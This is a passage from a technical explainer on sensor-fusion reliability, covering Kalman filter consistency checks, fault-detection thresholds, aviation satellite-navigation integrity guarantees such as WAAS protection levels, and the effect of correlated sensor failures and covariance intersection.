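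In Or's 1,200 simulated runs of a target-tracking problem, a tuning procedure that ignored the gate learned a noise variance 0.797 times the true one, because it treated the reduced NIS of the accepted readings as a sign of low noise. Correcting for the gate raised the ratio to 1.042. The NEES still averaged 4.4 instead of 4, so the filter remained slightly overconfident.

An engineer should therefore test a tuned filter on new data against an outside reference. For the corridor robot, the new data would come from other walls and the reference from a tape measure. The epidemic study describes its NEES and whiteness tests as internal consistency checks because its data came from a simulation.

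### Banks of filters

A single filter can show that something is wrong without identifying the cause. A filter bank helps find the cause by running several filters in parallel, each with a different assumption, and comparing their innovations. After each reading, the software multiplies each filter's weight by the probability density that filter gave to the reading, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

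Suppose one filter assumes laser noise of 0.1 m and another assumes 0.3 m. If the real noise is 0.3 m, a typical reading multiplies the odds in favour of the second filter by about 18. If it is 0.1 m, a typical reading multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 1.9. A few readings are therefore enough to identify the better filter when the noise is 0.3 m, but it takes perhaps ten when the noise is 0.1 m. If a third filter assumes a constant offset of 0.3 m, its predictions for a parked robot soon match those of a filter with no offset, so further readings stop changing the relative weights of those two filters.

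If a robot has at least three sensors, a bank of filters that each leave out one sensor can identify which sensor is wrong. With a laser, a sonar and a radar, the bank has three filters. If the laser reads 0.3 m too long, the filter without it has normal innovations, while the other two each combine the laser with a sensor that disagrees with it. With only two sensors, the robot could detect the disagreement but not tell which sensor was wrong. Satellite navigation receivers in aircraft compare satellites in a similar way. The method fails if two sensors share the same error. Guarding against any two simultaneous faults among ten sensors takes 45 filters, one for each pair left out.

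Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues' textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests the less demanding approach of tracking a separate moving average of the NIS for each sensor.

### False alarms and missed faults

The threshold trades false alarms against missed faults. Suppose the parked robot's filter has settled, with ten readings a second, and the laser suddenly starts reading 0.3 m too long, which is three standard deviations of its noise.

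| NIS threshold | False alarms with a healthy laser | Chance that the first bad reading passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.84 | 1,800 an hour | 15% |
| 6.63 | 360 an hour | 34% |
| 10.83 | 36 an hour | 61% |
| 23.93 | one every 28 hours | 97% |

No row in the table is satisfactory. Summing the NIS of the last ten readings works far better here. With a threshold of 47, false alarms are as rare as in the last row, and the monitor misses fewer than 1% of such jumps. It takes up to a second to respond, and a robot driving at 1 m/s travels a metre in that time.

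Another option is to wait for several alarms in a row. In *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a robot's status changes from healthy to suspect after a set number of consecutive alarms, and to faulty after a larger number. The monitor also stops declaring new faults when the filter's uncertainty is large, because the NIS then carries little information. For a healthy laser with independent errors, the chance that three given readings in a row all exceed 6.63 is one in a million, but a rule requiring three consecutive alarms would catch the 0.3 m jump within three readings less than 30% of the time. A person standing in the beam would also trigger the rule.

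*Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) reports simulations that used both kinds of test. Checking single readings caught isolated spikes but did poorly on intermittent dropouts, which required a moving average.

### How well monitors do in experiments

Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Schur-Neural KF*, tested gating on a simulated vehicle that measured its distance and direction to three beacons. After the first five steps, each step had a 10% chance of a fault that shifted all three direction readings by the same amount, between 9 and 11 standard deviations. Four filters rejected all six readings from a step when their NIS exceeded the 99% threshold for six quantities. None of the filters was given the correlation between the vehicle's motion noise and its sensor noise. Three used a neural network to correct the standard calculation.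 One of these three, Kim and colleagues' own, constrained the network so that the expected covariance of the innovations remained mathematically valid.

| Filter | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' filter | 94% | 2.5% | 81% |
| Same network without the constraint | 69% | 6.8% | 53% |
| Network that corrects the gain | 81% | 8.3% | 52% |
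| Standard filter with tuned uncertainty | 84% | 3.8% | 71% |

The threshold should have produced false alarms 1% of the time, but every filter exceeded that rate, probably in part because a missed fault corrupts the estimate that the filter compares with later readings. The faults were also large and frequent. If the best filter kept the same detection and false-alarm rates but only one reading in 1,000 were faulty, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real.

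A filter is harder to test on real flights. In *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) flew a drone outdoors for 23 minutes with three estimators, which combined motion sensors with a camera, a lidar and a radar respectively. When the researchers provoked failures with fast motion and featureless surfaces, the camera-based estimator's error went outside its own three-standard-deviation bounds. They explain that an estimator can absorb a disturbance into its estimates of the motion sensors' biases, which keeps its innovations small. The lidar-based estimator didn't report any uncertainty, so its NEES couldn't be computed.

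The researchers' own monitor detects failures from rapid fluctuations in the estimated velocity and does not use the innovations. It detected 51% to 58% of the labelled failures, and 60% to 84% of its alarms were correct. The labels came mostly from comparing the three estimators in windows of 0.1 s. If two agreed to within 0.2 m/s and the third differed from both by more, the researchers labelled the third faulty. They labelled the data by hand when more than one estimator drifted. The flights contained only about a minute and a half of failures, and the average speed in the healthy data was 0.14 m/s, so the results are weak evidence about fast flight.

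### Responding to an alarm

The table shows three things the corridor robot's filter could do with the surprising reading of 9.60 m.

| Response | New estimate | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Use the reading as normal | 9.40 m | 0.07 m |
| Reject it | 9.21 m | 0.10 m |
| Raise the laser's assumed noise to 0.38 m, which makes the NIS 1 | 9.23 m | 0.10 m |

When a second reading disagrees with the first, using it as normal still makes the filter more confident. Rejecting the second reading is right if that reading is faulty, but if the first was the faulty one, the robot keeps a wrong estimate with a small uncertainty. Until more readings arrive, a cautious planner should allow for both distances.

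The right response to a persistent fault depends on its cause. Gustafsson and Hendeby, in *Kalman Filter Properties*, recommend restarting a filter after outliers, missing data or numerical problems, and redesigning it if the motion or sensor model is wrong. Gammelli and colleagues suggest raising a failing sensor's assumed noise, or adding its bias to the state if the error looks systematic. In their example, rain degrades a car's camera while the radar keeps working. The software gives the camera less weight but keeps monitoring it, so it can restore that weight when the rain stops.

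A system can also hand control to a person or stop. Handing over control only helps if the person is ready to take it, and the operator in Tempe was not. Stopping is easy for a robot in a corridor but can be dangerous for a car on a motorway and impossible for an aircraft.

The robot's brakes should respond to a surprising reading whatever the position filter does with it, because a reading of 1.5 m in a corridor with a wall at 9 m may be a person. Under the beam model, random readings shorter than 2 m occur about 72 times an hour at ten readings a second. If the robot brakes only after two short readings in a row, and random readings are independent, they will stop it about once every seven hours. Waiting for the second reading delays braking by a tenth of a second.

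## How aviation bounds the error of satellite navigation

Aircraft can descend through cloud to 200 feet (61 m) above the ground using a position calculated from satellite signals. Regulators allow this because of a guarantee that the calculated height will be within 35 m of the true height, or the pilot will get a warning within six seconds, except in at most one or two approaches in ten million. This is the most developed safety guarantee in daily use that rests on an explicit sensor model.

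GPS alone can't provide the guarantee. It wasn't designed for landing aircraft, and it occasionally gives wrong positions without warning. The book chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* describes a remedy in which ground stations at known positions measure the errors in the satellite signals, and geostationary satellites broadcast corrections to aircraft, along with a bound on the error that remains after each correction. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run such a system, the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), for safety-critical use since 2003. Europe's counterpart is EGNOS.

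### From ranges to a height

A navigation satellite broadcasts timed signals and the details of its own orbit. The receiver measures how long a signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance, called a range. A timing error of one nanosecond therefore becomes a range error of 0.3 m. The measurement from satellite i is

zᵢ = dᵢ + c + eᵢ

Here dᵢ is the true distance, c is the error of the receiver's clock, expressed in metres, and eᵢ is the sum of all other errors. The clock error is the same for every satellite, so the receiver has four unknowns (three coordinates and c) and needs at least four satellites.

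The table lists the main parts of eᵢ, with figures from the same chapter. The ionosphere is the electrically charged upper atmosphere, which delays radio signals. The troposphere is the layer that contains the weather.

| Source of error | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite's orbit and clock | within 1.8 m, 95% of the time | within 0.33 m, 95% of the time |
| Ionosphere | about 8 m overhead on a quiet day | standard deviation from 0.2 m on a quiet day to over 3 m in a severe storm |
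| Troposphere | 2.4 m overhead, 25 m near the horizon | standard deviation of 0.12 m overhead, 1.23 m near the horizon |
| Reflections and receiver noise | depends on nearby surfaces | standard deviation below 0.13 m overhead, 0.45 m near the horizon |

The receiver treats the four remaining errors as independent and adds their variances to get σᵢ², the variance for that satellite.

The height error caused by range errors depends on where the satellites are. Suppose one satellite is directly overhead and three others are spread evenly around the sky, 30° above the horizon. If the aircraft climbs 1 m, the overhead range shrinks by 1 m and each of the others by 0.5 m. A clock error changes all four ranges equally, so the receiver has to calculate height from the difference between the overhead range and the average of the other three. That difference changes by only 0.5 m for each metre of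 height, so any error in it produces a height error twice as large. If the range errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 m, the height error has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 + 1/3), or about 2.3 m.

If the three lower satellites were at 60° instead, the factor of 2 would become 7.5 and the standard deviation 8.6 m, with exactly the same range errors. For any number of satellites, the receiver computes

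P = (GᵀWG)⁻¹

where each row of G contains the direction to one satellite and W contains the values 1/σᵢ². The third diagonal entry of P is the variance of the height. An error that is identical on every satellite ends up in the clock estimate and does not move the position at all.

### Protection levels and alert limits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the requirements using three terms. The alert limit is the largest position error an operation can tolerate. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error going out of tolerance and the warning. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning within that time. The European Union's *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists ICAO's values for two kinds of approach.

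| Approach | Vertical alert limit | Horizontal alert limit | Time to alert | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vertical guidance | 50 m | 40 m | 10 s | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Category I precision | 35 m to 10 m | 40 m | 6 s | 2 in 10 million per approach |

The 50 m limit supports descents to 250 feet, and both WAAS and EGNOS use 35 m for descents to 200 feet. Below that height, the pilot must be able to see the runway or abort the landing.

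A receiver can't compare its real error with the alert limit, because it doesn't know its real error. It computes a protection level instead, a distance that the error should almost never exceed. For height, the formula is

vertical protection level = 5.33 × standard deviation of the height

The multiplier comes from the permitted risk. WAAS allows a total risk of one in ten million per approach, half of ICAO's figure, and treats an approach as lasting 150 seconds. It assigns 98% of that risk, or 9.8 in 100 million, to height and 2% to horizontal position. The multiplier for height is 5.33 because a Gaussian variable has a 9.8 in 100 million probability of being more than 5.33 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction.

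If the standard deviation is 5 m, the protection level is 26.7 m, which is within the 35 m limit, so the aircraft may descend to 200 feet. If the standard deviation is 7 m, the protection level is 37.3 m and the aircraft may not descend to 200 feet, even though the real error may be only 1 m. It may still descend to 250 feet, where the limit is 50 m, provided the horizontal protection level is below 40 m. The protection level reaches the 35 m limit when the standard deviation is about 6.6 m.

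The European document adds two conditions for approaches to 200 feet, because a pilot who comes out of cloud 30 m too high or too low has little time to correct. In normal conditions, the probability of a height error above 10 m must be below one in ten million per approach. If something has failed, the probability of an error above 15 m must be below one in 100,000.

### Overbounding

The multiplier of 5.33 is right for Gaussian errors, but large range errors are more common than a fitted Gaussian implies. Suppose that 99% of errors come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m and 1% from one with a standard deviation of 3 m. The overall standard deviation is 1.04 m, and 5.33 times that is 5.5 m. Errors larger than 5.5 m would occur about once in 1,500 measurements.

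The solution is an overbound, a simple distribution that assigns at least as much probability to large errors as the true distribution. In this example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.5 m works for errors as rare as one in ten million. It raises the protection level for a single range from 5.5 m to 13.3 m. Engineers still use a Gaussian because a sum of independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, so the receiver needs only one number for each error. According to Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?*, the usual method is to widen the Gaussian until it bounds the collected samples of real errors.

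The guarantee concerns the position error, which is a weighted sum of range errors, and bounds on the individual range errors do not always give a bound on their sum. Suppose one error is +1 m or −1 m with equal probability and another is always zero. Let the bound for each be an independent coin toss between +1 m and −1 m. For any given size, each bound makes errors at least that large no less likely than they really are. But the real sum is always 1 m in size, while the two coin tosses cancel half the time, so the supposed bound gives errors of 1 m or more a probability of only one half.

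DeCleene proved in 2000 that this can't happen if the errors are independent and every distribution, true or bounding, is symmetric and has a single peak. The coin toss doesn't meet these conditions because its distribution has two peaks. Inside GNSS points out that the hard part is checking whether real errors meet them, since nobody knows their true distribution.

Real errors can also be lopsided or have a nonzero mean. A later method uses two Gaussians, one shifted left to cover the left tail and one shifted right to cover the right tail. The receiver adds the worst-case effect of the shifts to the protection level. If each of the four satellites in the first example could have a bias of up to 0.3 m, the height could be off by a further 1.2 m.

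An overbound also makes the service available less often, because it widens the protection level on every approach to cover errors that almost never happen. Some researchers therefore use bounding distributions that follow the real errors more closely. These must still be easy to combine and to describe in a short broadcast message.

### Threat models for faults and storms

An overbound covers the errors of a working system. Faults are too rare to provide the data needed to build an overbound for them, so engineers write a threat model instead. It describes the size, behaviour over time and probability of each fault they can think of, and they design a monitor to catch each one.

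A fault's contribution to the integrity risk is its probability multiplied by the probability that its monitor misses it. If a fault has a probability of one in 100,000 during an approach, and its monitor misses one dangerous case in 1,000, the fault contributes one in 100 million. The designers must show that every threat stays within its share of the allowed risk.

Some of the numbers come from experience. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* reports five GPS faults in orbit or clock data since 2008. In one, a clock jumped by the equivalent of 20 m. In two others, clocks drifted by about a metre a minute for roughly an hour. In the remaining two, satellites broadcast wrong orbits, with errors of around 10 m and more than 400 m. WAAS corrected the smaller errors that occurred within its view and warned users about those too large to correct.

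Other threats are based more on what could happen than on what has been recorded. GPS has never broadcast faulty orbit and clock data for several satellites at once, but the Russian system GLONASS has, so the threat model includes this fault. ICAO's model of distorted signals covers timing faults of up to 120 nanoseconds in the shape of the signal, although the GPS specification allows only 10 nanoseconds in normal operation.

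The most complicated software in WAAS is a large Kalman filter that estimates the satellites' orbits and clocks. The filter has been very accurate, but the engineers treat it as an untrusted component because nobody has analysed all the ways it could fail. A much simpler safety monitor compares the filter's corrections with measurements from the ground stations and chooses the error bound to broadcast. If measurements from two of the receivers at one station differ from a satellite's correction by more than a threshold, WAAS signals every aircraft not to use that satellite.

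Ionospheric storms need a different kind of monitor because the ionosphere changes between the ground stations, where it isn't measured. WAAS assumes that the delay around each point of a grid varies like a tilted plane, plus some random scatter. This assumption usually works well over North America. But on one severely disturbed day, the delay ranged from almost zero to over 20 m among nearby places that had all had a delay of about 8 m the day before.

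A chi-square test, like the one for a filter's innovations, compares the measurements with the fitted plane. If they disagree too much, WAAS raises the error bounds around that grid point to a very high value for some time. The aircraft's vertical protection level then exceeds 35 m and the approach becomes unavailable, although horizontal guidance continues. Some storms could fall between the stations' lines of sight, so WAAS always assumes more scatter than it expects, keeps the bounds raised after the ionosphere seems to have calmed down, and widens them wherever measurements are sparse.

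### Receivers that check satellites against each other

An aircraft beyond the reach of a ground network can still check its satellite measurements against each other, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). With five satellites, the receiver has one more measurement than unknowns, so it can test whether all five ranges agree on a position. With six, it can usually identify a faulty satellite by leaving each one out in turn, as a filter bank does with sensors.

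Which faults the test can detect depends on how the satellites are arranged. If the earlier example had four satellites at 30° above the horizon instead of three, plus the one overhead, the receiver would have five ranges but couldn't detect an error in the overhead one. The other four can't separate height from clock error on their own, so they can't be used to check the overhead range. A receiver must therefore work out which faults it could detect with the satellites in view before it relies on the test.

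The advanced version, ARAIM, uses satellites from several constellations, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo, and two radio frequencies. The ionosphere delays the lower frequency about 1.8 times as much as the higher one, so a receiver can calculate the delay from the difference between the two ranges. If the lower-frequency range is 6.3 m longer, the delay on the higher frequency is about 8 m. Combining the two ranges to remove the delay gives a range about 2.6 times as noisy as a single-frequency one.

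For every fault k that it considers, an ARAIM receiver also computes a position without the affected satellites. It raises an alarm if this position differs from the full one by more than a threshold Tₖ. Leaving out the terms for bias, the protection level is the smallest value of VPL for which

2Q(VPL / σ₀) + Σₖ pₖ Q((VPL − Tₖ) / σₖ)

stays within the permitted risk. Here Q(y) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds y, pₖ is the probability of fault k, and σ₀ and σₖ are the standard deviations of the height with all satellites and without the suspect ones. Suppose σ₀ is 2 m, and the only possible fault has a probability of one in 100,000, a threshold of 10 m and a σₖ of 3 m. The protection level for a risk of one in ten million is then 17.0 m, against 10.7 m if faults never happened.

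A ground authority sends the receiver the fault probabilities and error bounds in an integrity support message. An FAA study examined the format of that message and the threats to approaches down to 200 feet. In 2026, aircraft that descend to 200 feet on satellite guidance still use augmentation systems such as WAAS and EGNOS rather than ARAIM.

### The operating record

The error in a WAAS position has not exceeded its protection level for longer than the permitted time since the system became publicly available in August 2000, according to the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026). The report covers October to December 2025, when the FAA compared WAAS positions with known ones at 41 sites about once a second. For each site, it divides the protection level at the moment of the largest error by that error. A ratio below 1 would mean the bound had failed.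 The lowest ratio was 2.97, in Puerto Vallarta.

These bounds are much wider than ordinary errors. Across sites in the mainland United States, the 95th percentile of the height error ranged from 0.84 m to 1.69 m, and the 99th percentile of the vertical protection level ranged from 20.4 m to 31.1 m.

The clean record alone does not show that the risk is as low as WAAS requires. One site has recorded about 5.3 million periods of 150 seconds since August 2000. With no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about six in ten million per approach, even if all those periods were independent. This is six times the risk that WAAS allows. Data from dozens of sites would bring the limit below the target if their errors were unrelated, but neighbouring sites use many of the same satellites and sit under the same ionosphere. The safety argument therefore also has to rely on the overbounds and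 threat models.

The guarantee reduces availability. In October 2025, geomagnetic activity reduced some WAAS service, mostly in Canada, on every day but one. On 12 October, a storm degraded service for approaches down to 200 feet in Canada from early afternoon until after midnight, Universal Time. Over the last quarter of 2025, these approaches were available 100% of the time in Atlanta and 98.93% of the time in Barrow, Alaska.

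During the geomagnetic storms of late October 2003, WAAS withdrew vertical guidance for about 15 hours on one day and 11 hours on the next, as it was designed to do when it could no longer guarantee the service.

On 1 January 2004, the atomic clock on an ageing GPS satellite failed. The satellite kept broadcasting as if it were healthy for nearly three hours, and by the end its range error was hundreds of kilometres. A receiver with no monitoring could have used its signal.

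In January 2016, the GPS operators' ground software sent out wrong data for converting GPS time to Coordinated Universal Time, and several satellites broadcast data that was off by 13 microseconds. A timing error of that size in the range measurements would equal almost 4 km. Positions stayed correct because receivers do not use that conversion to compute them, but equipment that relied on GPS for the time of day was affected. Because the fault hit several satellites at once, it is a useful warning against assuming in threat models that simultaneous faults are unlikely.

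Systems nearer the equator face a more turbulent ionosphere. Coordinates' *GNSS SBAS Constellation Specific Monthly Analysis Summary* (2026) reports that on a representative day in April 2026, the horizontal protection level of India's GAGAN rose to nearly 75 m from its normal 10 to 30 m. An aircraft couldn't have used GAGAN at that time for a precision approach with a 40 m limit.

### Why the method works for aircraft

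The sensor model is manageable because only a few physical effects matter. The designers consider eight sources of error, most of which involve the satellite or the atmosphere. An aircraft in flight has a clear view of the sky, so the scene around the sensor, which is the hardest part of most sensor models, has little effect.

The true positions of the ground stations are also known, unlike the corridor robot's. WAAS has 38 stations with carefully surveyed antennas, and it can check continuously at each one whether the errors agree with the reported uncertainty. For the robot, someone would have to measure the true position by hand. If the corrections give a station a position too far from its surveyed one, WAAS can raise the bounds or withdraw a satellite. Engineers have also collected data on satellite errors for decades, and the published histograms of GPS orbit and clock errors alone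 cover four years.

The proof also needs to cover only a narrow operation. An approach lasts about 150 seconds, follows a published path and ends with the pilot looking at the runway.

Finally, the system may declare itself unavailable, and aviation has rules for what the crew does next. The requirements are therefore more lenient about interruptions than about integrity. ICAO wants the probability of losing the service in the middle of an approach to be below 8 in a million per 15 seconds. European Union figures for EGNOS are around 100 in a million in the core of its service area and worse elsewhere. ICAO's guidance lets authorities publish approaches anyway if they take measures to cope with interruptions. The integrity requirement, which EGNOS meets, has no such allowance.

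Aircraft need a backup when the guarantee on satellite navigation error is withdrawn. The FAA plans to reduce the number of instrument landing systems at smaller airports where most aircraft can fly WAAS approaches, but it is strengthening a network of ground beacons for GPS outages (FAA, 2026). It is also working on ways to authenticate satellite signals, because the error model assumes that the signals come from the satellites and not from a transmitter that imitates them.

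### Ships, cars and robots

The same formulas are no longer valid even a short distance from the airport. According to the European document, the aviation model doesn't hold for ships, which sail near port buildings, bridges and other vessels that block or reflect signals. The EU therefore offers a separate maritime service. In cities, reflections can shift a position by a few tens of metres. EGNOS can't correct this error because it is specific to the receiver's location and doesn't affect the ground stations.

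GPS World notes that aviation's idea of integrity also differs from what most other users would expect. Aviation requires the bound to hold in the worst conditions that the threat models allow. A delivery company might care more about how often its vans' reported positions are wrong on average, and would have little use for a bound that is usually ten times too wide.

A car also needs much tighter bounds. A car 1.8 m wide, centered in a lane 3.5 m wide, has 0.85 m to spare on each side. With a multiplier of 5.33, the standard deviation of its sideways position error would have to be below 0.16 m. The FAA reports horizontal protection levels of 11 m to 19 m for the mainland United States, at the 99% mark and under an open sky.

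To reach such precision, engineers combine satellite ranges with data from motion sensors in a Kalman filter. *A New Look at Bounding Integrity Risk* explains that the standard overbounding argument assumes independent noise, which is reasonable for a receiver that computes each position from a single set of ranges. A Kalman filter, however, also combines measurements from different moments. A reflection may last for minutes, and the filter would then count the same error many times, as in the case of the corridor laser. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* develops two ways to model these correlations so that the bound still holds for linear estimators, with land vehicles as well as aircraft in mind. Engineers still have to find out how long reflections last in real streets and how large the resulting errors get.

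The corridor robot could compute a protection level by multiplying its standard deviation of 0.0995 m by 5.33, which gives 0.53 m. But this covers only the errors of a laser that hits the wall. If the robot meets a glass door on one run in 1,000, and the laser never detects such doors, the bound fails about 10,000 times as often as aviation permits. A Gaussian wide enough to fix this would make the bound too large to be useful. A sonar that missed only one glass door in 10,000 would reduce the risk to one in ten million per run, as long as the robot stopped whenever the sonar detected something.

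## Combining sensors whose errors may be related

Adding a sonar cut the corridor robot's risk at glass doors by a factor of 10,000, which no improvement to the laser could have done. Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by fitting several sensors and designing the machine so that it causes harm only if all of them fail at once. How much this helps depends on whether the sensors fail independently.

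### Multiplying failure rates

Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard rule that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². They suggest applying this rule to a car that detects objects separately with lidar, cameras and radar. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, independent misses would coincide for one pedestrian in a million.

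Redundancy also greatly reduces the amount of test data needed. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that a pair of sensors misses at most one pedestrian in a million takes 3 million pedestrians, none of them missed by both sensors. If the sensors' errors are independent, testers need only show that each sensor misses at most one in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 pedestrians per sensor. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated that directly proving a car's perception better than a human's would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent systems would reduce this to 52 million, and three to 1.5 million.

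ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. It similarly allows two components that each meet grade B to satisfy a grade D requirement together if they are "sufficiently independent". *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that this condition is hard to check when software faults and the sensors' own limits can interact.

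### When a tenth of failures share a cause

Suppose each sensor still fails once in 1,000 cases, but a tenth of those failures come from something that disables both. If p is the failure rate of one sensor and β is the shared fraction, then

joint rate = βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ one in 10,000

This is 100 times the rate for independent sensors, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Even if β is only 1%, the joint rate is 11 in a million instead of one in a million. Reliability engineers call β the beta factor. Lagos and Ávila (2026) use it in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* to calibrate 31 failure models to the same degree of dependence.

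If the engineer makes both sensors ten times more reliable but β stays at 10%, the joint rate falls only tenfold, not a hundredfold. Adding a third sensor that the same cause disables leaves the joint rate at one in 10,000.

Sensor failures can also be linked when no event is certain to disable both sensors. Suppose 1% of pedestrians appear in fog, and each sensor misses 9% of pedestrians in fog and one in 10,000 in clear weather. Each sensor then misses about one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same pedestrian about once in 12,000, almost always in fog. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a statistical model for dependent sensor errors, the beta-binomial, in which all the sensors share a failure probability that varies from one occasion to the next.

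If the car in this example did not drive in fog, the joint rate would fall to one in 100 million. Knowing the shared cause can therefore help more than a better sensor, as long as the car reliably detects fog.

### What sensors have in common

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, catalogue the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by cause. Fog weakens the signals of cameras and lidars at the same time, while rain, snow and dirt affect all three sensors. Poor visibility affects radar much less, which is a good reason to include it, but water and dirt on its cover still weaken its signal.

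Timing faults can affect all the sensors at once because they arise in the computer. Suppose the corridor robot drives towards the wall at 1 m/s and its software treats every reading as 0.1 s newer than it is. The laser and the sonar agree, but both put the wall 0.1 m too far away. In a car at 30 m/s, the same delay would cause a 3 m error.

Calibration errors are similar. If the laser and the sonar share a bracket and a knock pushes it back by 5 cm, both readings of the distance from the bumper will be 5 cm too long. Possenti and colleagues note that each sensor still appears to work normally after a calibration fault, and that giving one sensor more weight doesn't remove the error. They recommend checking the sensors against each other, which would reveal a shift in one sensor but not in the whole bracket.

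Sensors that share no hardware can still have related errors if they use the same map. If the map shows a wall 0.2 m out of place, camera and lidar position estimates that rely on that wall will both inherit the error. Gammelli and colleagues list reused maps among the sources of unknown correlation.

Neural networks can make errors on the same inputs even if their designs differ. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and measured how often both were wrong about the same image. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 when the two networks were trained on the same images and about 0.58 when they were trained on separate ones. Changing the design of one network made almost no difference. The networks trained on separate images were also slightly less accurate, so the calculated share of letters that both got wrong was about 6.5% in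 either case. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1% of letters.

The researchers could remove the correlation between the networks' errors by training with a special penalty, but this made the networks less accurate. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different direction, to imitate different sensors, helped more, but the errors were still far from independent. The networks were small and the images simple, so the numbers do not apply to modern cars.

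### Joint misses on real roads

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The table compares the share of objects that both missed with the share expected if their misses had been independent.

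| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The correlation between the two detectors' misses is about 0.40 overall and 0.16 within 10 m. Part of the overall correlation comes from distance, because distant objects are harder for both to detect.

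These miss rates are much higher than those of a working car. Cao and colleagues counted an object as missed if the detector found it but placed it badly, and they evaluated each scene separately, whereas a car sees the same pedestrian many times as it approaches. They also did not separate the results by weather.

Within 10 m, the measured joint miss rate is only 1.8 times the rate expected from independent sensors because the individual miss rates are high. If two sensors each failed once in 1,000 cases with the same correlation of 0.16, they would fail together about 160 times as often as independent sensors. Rare failures may be more or less correlated than frequent ones, and we can't tell which from a table of frequent misses.

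### The cost of proving independence

Gottschalk and colleagues write the joint failure rate of two equally reliable systems in terms of the correlation ρ between their failures:

joint rate ≈ ρp + p²

Redundancy therefore gives its full benefit only if ρ is about as small as p. A correlation of just 0.01 limits the reduction in test data to a factor of about 100, from 1.5 trillion images to 15 billion instead of 52 million.

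Testers also need evidence that the correlation is low. To show that ρ is below 0.001, they need about 3 million cases in which they observe both sensors, even if the true correlation is zero. Testing the pair directly for a joint failure rate of one in a million would take as many cases, so relying on a low correlation doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

Testers can instead create a known shared cause of error, such as fog, and count how often the sensors miss together, as with the glass door. This takes far less data, but covers only the causes the engineers have listed. Threat models in aviation have the same limit.

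### Merging estimates with unknown correlation

Related errors matter even when every sensor is working, because software merges the sensors' estimates into one. Let x₁ and x₂ be two estimates of the same state, with covariances P₁ and P₂. The ordinary formula assumes that their errors are independent:

P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹

x = P (P₁⁻¹ x₁ + P₂⁻¹ x₂)

The inverse of a covariance measures how much information an estimate contains, and the formula adds the information from the two estimates. If both contain the same information, the formula counts it twice. Suppose a robot knows a door's position to within 0.1 m and sends its estimate to a second robot, which has never seen the door and sends the estimate back. If the first robot merges the returned estimate with its own as though it were new, the calculated information doubles. After ten such exchanges without any new readings, the robot reports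 an uncertainty of 0.003 m.

Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, explain that networks of vehicles constantly face this problem, because nobody can keep track of which sensor supplied which piece of information. Julier and Uhlmann proposed a remedy in the 1990s, called covariance intersection:

P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹

x = P [ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂]

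The software chooses the weight ω between 0 and 1 that makes P smallest, for instance by minimising the sum of the variances. The two robots could then exchange the door's position indefinitely without changing its reported uncertainty.

Suppose one estimate of a robot's position has a variance of 1 along the corridor and 4 across it, and the other has 4 along and 1 across. In matrix form, P₁ = diag(1, 4) and P₂ = diag(4, 1). On each axis, the ordinary formula gives

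1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8

By symmetry, the best weight for covariance intersection is ω = ½, which gives

1 / (½ × 1 + ½ × ¼) = 1.6

Both formulas give the same estimate of the robot's position but report different uncertainties. The true variance on each axis is 0.8 if the errors are independent, 1.12 if their correlation is 0.5, and 1.44 if they are perfectly correlated. The ordinary formula reports 0.8, which is right only in the first case. The other formula reports 1.6, which is large enough in all three.

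Covariance intersection never reports too small a variance as long as its inputs don't. The proof takes three steps:

1. In any direction, the error of the merged estimate is a weighted average, ωa + (1 − ω)b, where a depends only on the first estimate's error and b only on the second's.
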